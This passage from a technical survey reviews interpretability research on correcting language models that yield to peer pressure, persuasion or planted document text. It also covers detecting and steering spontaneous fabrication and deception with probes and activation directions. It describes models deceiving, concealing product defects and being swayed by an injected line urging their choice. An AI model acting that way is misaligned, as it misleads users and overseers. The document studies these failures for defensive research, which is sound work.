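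*DoLa* (2023) introduced a method that also compares early and late layers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the comparison. It keeps the final layer's prediction $q_L$ and divides it by the prediction $q_\ell$ of an earlier layer:

$$\text{score}(v) = \ln\frac{q_L(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The score applies only to tokens $v$ that the final layer already makes fairly probable. It favours whatever the late layers add, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges there. In a run misled by false examples, the late layers add the false label. If the correct label falls from 0.5 at a middle layer to 0.3 at the last, while the false label rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratios of last-layer to middle-layer probability are 0.6 and 2.0. The contrast would then widen the false label's lead from 2:1 to more than 3:1.

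Choosing the earlier layer is also difficult. In tests with a fixed layer on LLaMA-7B, the best layer differed between datasets, and even between two random tenths of the same set of arithmetic problems. DoLa therefore picks a layer separately for each token, from a range the user has already validated. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested DoLa on more models. Outside the original Llama family and Pythia, most of the improvements were not significant. Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B got slightly worse on some measures.

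*Steering off Course* blames the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. If an early layer gives every answer the same probability, dividing by that probability can't change the ranking of the answers. This fits the evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, where the correct letter becomes readable only at layer 17. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to improve the choice of contrast layer by using attention.

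### Removing the pressure without restoring the answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo changed the activations in Llama-3.1-8B while three peers argued for a wrong answer. In one experiment, they used a sparse autoencoder at layer 19 to find the 100 features that changed most under pressure, and clamped each to its average value in honest runs. In the other, they took the mean pressured activation minus the mean honest one at layer 25, and subtracted a multiple of this vector from the activations in every pressured run.

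| Change in probability (points) | Clamping features | Subtracting a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer the peers argued for | −21.9 | −32.5 |
| Correct answer | +3.5 | +10.5 |
| Other two wrong answers together | about +18.4 | about +22.0 |
| Correct answer, if all three shared the gain equally | +7.3 | +10.8 |

The last two rows are simple arithmetic, assuming that nearly all the probability lies on the four letters. The correct answer received almost exactly a third of the freed probability under subtraction and less under clamping, so neither intervention favoured it over the remaining wrong answers.

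Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure mainly suppresses features the model uses for sound reasoning, and that the model then picks from whatever remains. Their evidence is that restoring only the features that pressure had weakened lowered the wrong answer's probability by 15.6 points, while restoring only those it had strengthened did almost nothing.

The design of the interventions may explain the weak recovery better. Both use averages over hundreds of questions. The correct letter is (D) for some questions and (A) for others, so an average contains almost no information about the answer to any one of them. Both also act after layers 14 to 18, where the pressure takes effect, so the heads that retrieve the answer have already run. Subtracting the direction at layer 12 instead would show how much of the weak recovery comes from intervening too late.

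The subtraction may instead just make the model less certain, which would be an even simpler explanation. Flattening the probabilities would lower the leading letter's probability and raise the other three by similar amounts, which is what happened. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would be a natural way to test this.

Prompt changes offer another benchmark. The best defensive system prompt that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested lowered the flip rate by 65 points on the attack it targeted, but by only 28 points when the peers made a bare assertion and 14 when there were no peers. Having one of the three peers argue for the correct answer worked in a much wider range of settings. It lowered the flip rate from 75.75 to 5.25 percent when the arguments came in a user's message, from 97.75 to 24.5 percent when they appeared as the model's own replies, and from 97.75 to 44.25 percent when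 they came from a tool. Simply stating the correct answer produced 80 to 90 percent of this effect, so the dissenter helps mostly by supplying the answer.

### A small correction to the decision heads

The most precise repair so far comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that persuasion works largely by redirecting the attention of a few decision heads. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a key, $W_K h$, computed from the stream $h$ at each earlier position. Sun and colleagues froze the model and added a trained correction to each decision head's keys:

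$$W_K h \;\rightarrow\; W_K h + B(A^\top h)$$

Here $A^\top h$ extracts two numbers from the stream, and $B$ converts them into a correction. In Llama-3-8B, this adds about 8,400 trained parameters per head. The correction changes only the attention from the last position, where the model produces its answer. Training favoured the correct option over the promoted one and discouraged changes on neutral prompts.

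They also trained corrections for a second task, in which a model picks the best of four web documents for a query. The attack adds a line to one document urging the model to choose it. The table gives the range over four models.

| | Factual questions | Choosing a source |
|---|---|---|
| Effect under attack | Accuracy up by 12.3 to 41.3 points | Promoted source chosen 28.8 to 47.1 points less often |
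| Ordinary decisions preserved | 95.2 to 96.4% | 68.0 to 82.4% |

On factual questions, these results come close to the original hope, and the controls are good. Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of correction on random heads in the same layers, and also applied random corrections of matched size. Both had negligible effects. Reversing the sign of the trained correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points, so the correction evidently controls how easily the model gives in.

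The damage is much greater in source selection, where the correction changes between 18 and 32 percent of ordinary choices. One likely reason is that several documents may suit a query almost equally well, so a slight shift of attention changes which one the model selects. The preservation figure for factual questions covers only questions the model had answered correctly, where the correct option probably had a clear lead.

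It is also unclear whether the correction would work against a new kind of manipulation. The test questions were new, but the persuasive passages were of the same kinds as in training, and all came before the answer options. When a user states an opinion after the options, the option tokens contain no information about it. The correction would then have to work without information about which wrong option the user prefers.

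### Why the best probe can be a poor lever

More generally, researchers may be unable to change the answer at a place where they can read a difference between two runs. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 2 on a noisy coordinate, with variance 4 within each group, and by 1 on a quiet coordinate, with variance 0.04. The best linear probe relies almost entirely on the quiet coordinate and separates the groups almost perfectly. But suppose later layers take the answer from the noisy coordinate. A step of length 1 along the probe's direction moves that coordinate by only 0.02, while an equal step along the difference between the means moves it by 0.89.

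Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in real models. They constructed a range of directions between the two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that avoids noisy coordinates, and a very large one gives $\Delta\mu$ itself. They used each direction both as a probe and for steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength until every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

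The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, with $\lambda$ close to the average variance within the classes. Probing with $\Delta\mu$ itself gave AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering were much closer to $\Delta\mu$. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 percent as far as steering with $\Delta\mu$ did. The same gap between the best directions for probing and steering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

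How much worse a probe steers than the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ depends on the concept. For sentiment, the best probe did about as well. Sadeghi and Becker studied true and false answers, not honest and misled runs, but their result supports using mean differences for steering even when a trained probe detects truth better.

### Detecting an invented country

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a wider gap between detecting a problem and correcting it. They asked Gemma-2-2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe distinguished the invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model usually made up an answer. Adding the mean difference between the two groups, a direction that also detected the invented names perfectly, made the model refuse less often.

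Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a detection direction and a refusal direction, both built from rows of the output matrix. The detection direction is the average row for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "Paris". Its cosine with the refusal direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They treat this consistent value as a signature of the gap between knowing and acting.

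The lists of words may explain the cosine between the two directions. Both directions have "I" on the promoted side and "The" on the opposing side, while "It" is on the promoted side of one and the opposing side of the other. If the rows for different words were equally long and perpendicular, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The failed steering is better evidence of a gap than the angle is, and Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work.

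Steering with the detection direction, rotated 15 degrees towards refusal, raised refusals on new questions from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler ones, with one unwarranted refusal among 55 real questions. This test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so it didn't isolate the effect of the rotation. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the rotated direction produced refusals for 18 and the unrotated one for 17. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the original direction.

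In one case, the same direction both detected a behavior and removed it completely. Gemma normally puts a code-block marker around structured data, and the direction was the output matrix's row for an opening brace minus its row for that marker. This agreement was almost inevitable, because Galeone and colleagues added the direction in the last six layers, and the output matrix converts it directly into a choice between those two tokens. When an answer depends on recalling a fact, there is no such direct route from a direction to the output.

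### Steering from an uninformative token

Luikham found a similar difference between token positions in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe could barely detect spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt, yet directions taken from that token steered the model better than directions taken from its replies. Luikham derived the directions at layers 19 to 32 and added them at every token during generation.

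The clearest test used scenarios in which the model fabricated without being instructed to. Steering against the direction for instructed fabrication made 28 of 29 replies honest (96.55 percent), and steering against the direction for spontaneous fabrication made 25 of 29 honest (86.2 percent). Steering with random directions at the same strength made an average of 35 percent honest, so more than a third of the apparent success could come from any disturbance to the model. Stronger steering made the text less coherent.

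The instructed direction probably works because it contains the difference between an instruction to be honest and one to fabricate, so adding it resembles changing the instruction. That can't explain why the spontaneous direction also works. The two directions were almost perpendicular at layer 35. If they were also nearly perpendicular at the layers where Luikham steered, two largely unrelated directions both restored honesty. In that case, the success of either one would be weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to deceive.

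Glover's *Caught and Corrected* reports better agreement between reading and steering. Glover computed a direction from the mean difference between honest and deceptive replies that four models of 4 to 70 billion parameters gave without being told which kind to give. The direction detected deception with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. When the prompt ordered the models to conceal a problem, adding the direction raised the share of honest replies from at most 7 percent to between 77 and 99 percent. However, the direction detected deception at 17 to 60 layers per model and corrected it at only 3 to 9.

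Glover's examples also show why "honest" needs a strict definition. In one scenario, a battery loses about 40 percent of its capacity in six months. The steered model tells the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable", and the grader rates this reply as 0 percent deceptive. The model no longer hides the defect but now exaggerates it. The equivalent in the helium example would be to reject hydrogen and then choose another wrong element.

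### Where steering works best

Reading and steering results can be correlated across layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared how well each layer separated requests that a model refuses from those it accepts with how strongly steering at that layer changed the model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.945 over the eight layers steered. But both quantities rose with depth, which would produce a high correlation even if they had no closer connection. At the earliest layers, separation was already 65 to 88 percent, while steering had no effect or a slightly negative one.

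*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) searched every layer of four models for the best place to steer each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy. The best layers were 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 in Mistral and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. In Llama, this range starts where patching first counteracts a user's opinion and ends just before layer 17, where the model settles on a letter. In Qwen, the range is a few layers before the decoded answers diverge at layer 22. This gives some support to the staged view, which suggests intervening before the answer forms.

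But steering at the same layers also worked well for behaviours that have little to do with agreeing with a user. In Llama 2, the best layer was 12 for sycophancy, 11 for survival instinct and 13 for the other five behaviours. The search may have found the depth at which these models respond best to steering of any kind. A researcher could find that depth by trial and error, without first locating the divergence.

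### The dispute over localization and editing

The same question arose earlier in research on editing the facts a model has stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts GPT-J had learned. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of patching. They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, restored the activations from a noise-free run, around one layer at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then used the editing method ROME to change a single layer's weights so that the model would state something false instead.

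The size of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, tracing effect and edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). Over all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent.

These figures make the case look somewhat stronger than it is, because ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, layer choice explained less of the variance, 58.5 percent on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They conclude that tracing shows where a run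 carries a fact, which is a different question from where a change would be most effective.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in a model. They began with the 16 attention heads in Alpaca-7B whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding a mean-difference vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while adding one to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this result would show that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

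They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were sufficient. A trained edit can write whatever signal the later layers use, even through a head that normally has nothing to do with truth.

In Sun and colleagues' control, by contrast, corrections trained on random heads did almost nothing. The results probably differ because Wang and Veitch's edits could write a new vector into the residual stream, while Sun and colleagues' correction could only change where a head attends. Changing where a head attends gives it nothing useful to copy if it never copies the answer options. The failure of random heads is therefore much better evidence of location when the edit is this restricted.

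*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localization more directly. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from components that convert the fact into the required output. Editing the lookup components made changes more robust because the model could not retrieve the old fact through another question format, whereas editing the output components left the source of the fact intact. In the helium example, this suggests intervening on the heads that bring in the user's opinion rather than on those that write the letter. But the two problems differ because the user's opinion is in the prompt, not in the weights.

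### A late decision that resists steering

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied mistakes in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation, using five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. No one misleads the model, but the error appears at one token, as in the helium example. For each model and type of problem, the paper compared how often the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers with how often subtracting a "minus" direction changed a minus to a plus.

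The wrong sign's lead peaked in the late layers in 70 to 100 percent of errors, but steering flipped from 4 to 93 percent of the signs. Phi-4's peaks were the most consistently located, with 97 to 100 percent in the late layers, yet it was by far the hardest model to steer, with about 4 percent of signs flipped. On one type of problem, its typical margin for the wrong sign was 17.8 logits, and removing the contributions of its 15 most important layers reduced that margin by only 1.3 logits.

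A late peak only weakly localizes a decision, because a preference that grows steadily towards the output will always peak late. The comparison therefore leaves open whether more precise locations, such as opinion heads, could guide steering. But it shows that a model can spread a decision over many layers, with so large a margin that an otherwise effective intervention barely changes it.

Successful interventions can also break correct answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the direction that corrected wrong minus signs in matrix problems broke 95 percent of the correct ones too, but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. It removed minus signs whether or not they were mistakes. Random directions of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so the intervention would have looked excellent if it had been compared only with them and not tested on correct answers.

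Researchers would benefit from knowing in advance which models will respond to a local change. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which used records of human corrections to locate failures in AI agents, tested measurements that take little compute in five model families. None of them could predict whether localized editing would work better than training the model to imitate the corrections.

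### Why patching from an honest run is not a repair

Patching seems to do what these methods mostly fail to do. Peer pressure had lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3.1-8B by 76.4 points. The table compares three changes that Kumarappan and Mujoo made to the model under that pressure.

| Change to the pressured run | Correct answer's gain | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the honest state at layer 18 or later | About 74 points | 97% |
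| Subtract an average direction | 10.5 points | 14% |
| Clamp 100 features to honest averages | 3.5 points | 5% |

The patch works so well because it contains the honest run's information about this question, including the answer from about layer 17 onwards. To make the patch, someone has to remove the misleading text and run the plain question through the model. Anyone who does that already has the honest answer, so applying the patch only adds a second run that returns the same letter.

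Patching is still useful for diagnosis. It shows how much of the loss an ideal change at one place could undo, and it can rule out places where even an ideal change has no effect. But it doesn't provide a way to compute that change from the misled run alone. Averaging over many honest runs avoids the need for a matching prompt, but it removes the details of the individual question. When Agarwal and colleagues copied the average state from correct calculations into incorrect ones, they repaired almost nothing.

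Deleting an attention head doesn't require an honest run. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, deleting a single opinion head restored many correct answers with little loss of performance on plain questions. But the plain questions contained no opinion, so the results don't cover cases where the user is right. If the model would wrongly answer hydrogen on its own and the user correctly suggests helium, deleting the head may keep that correction from reaching the answer.
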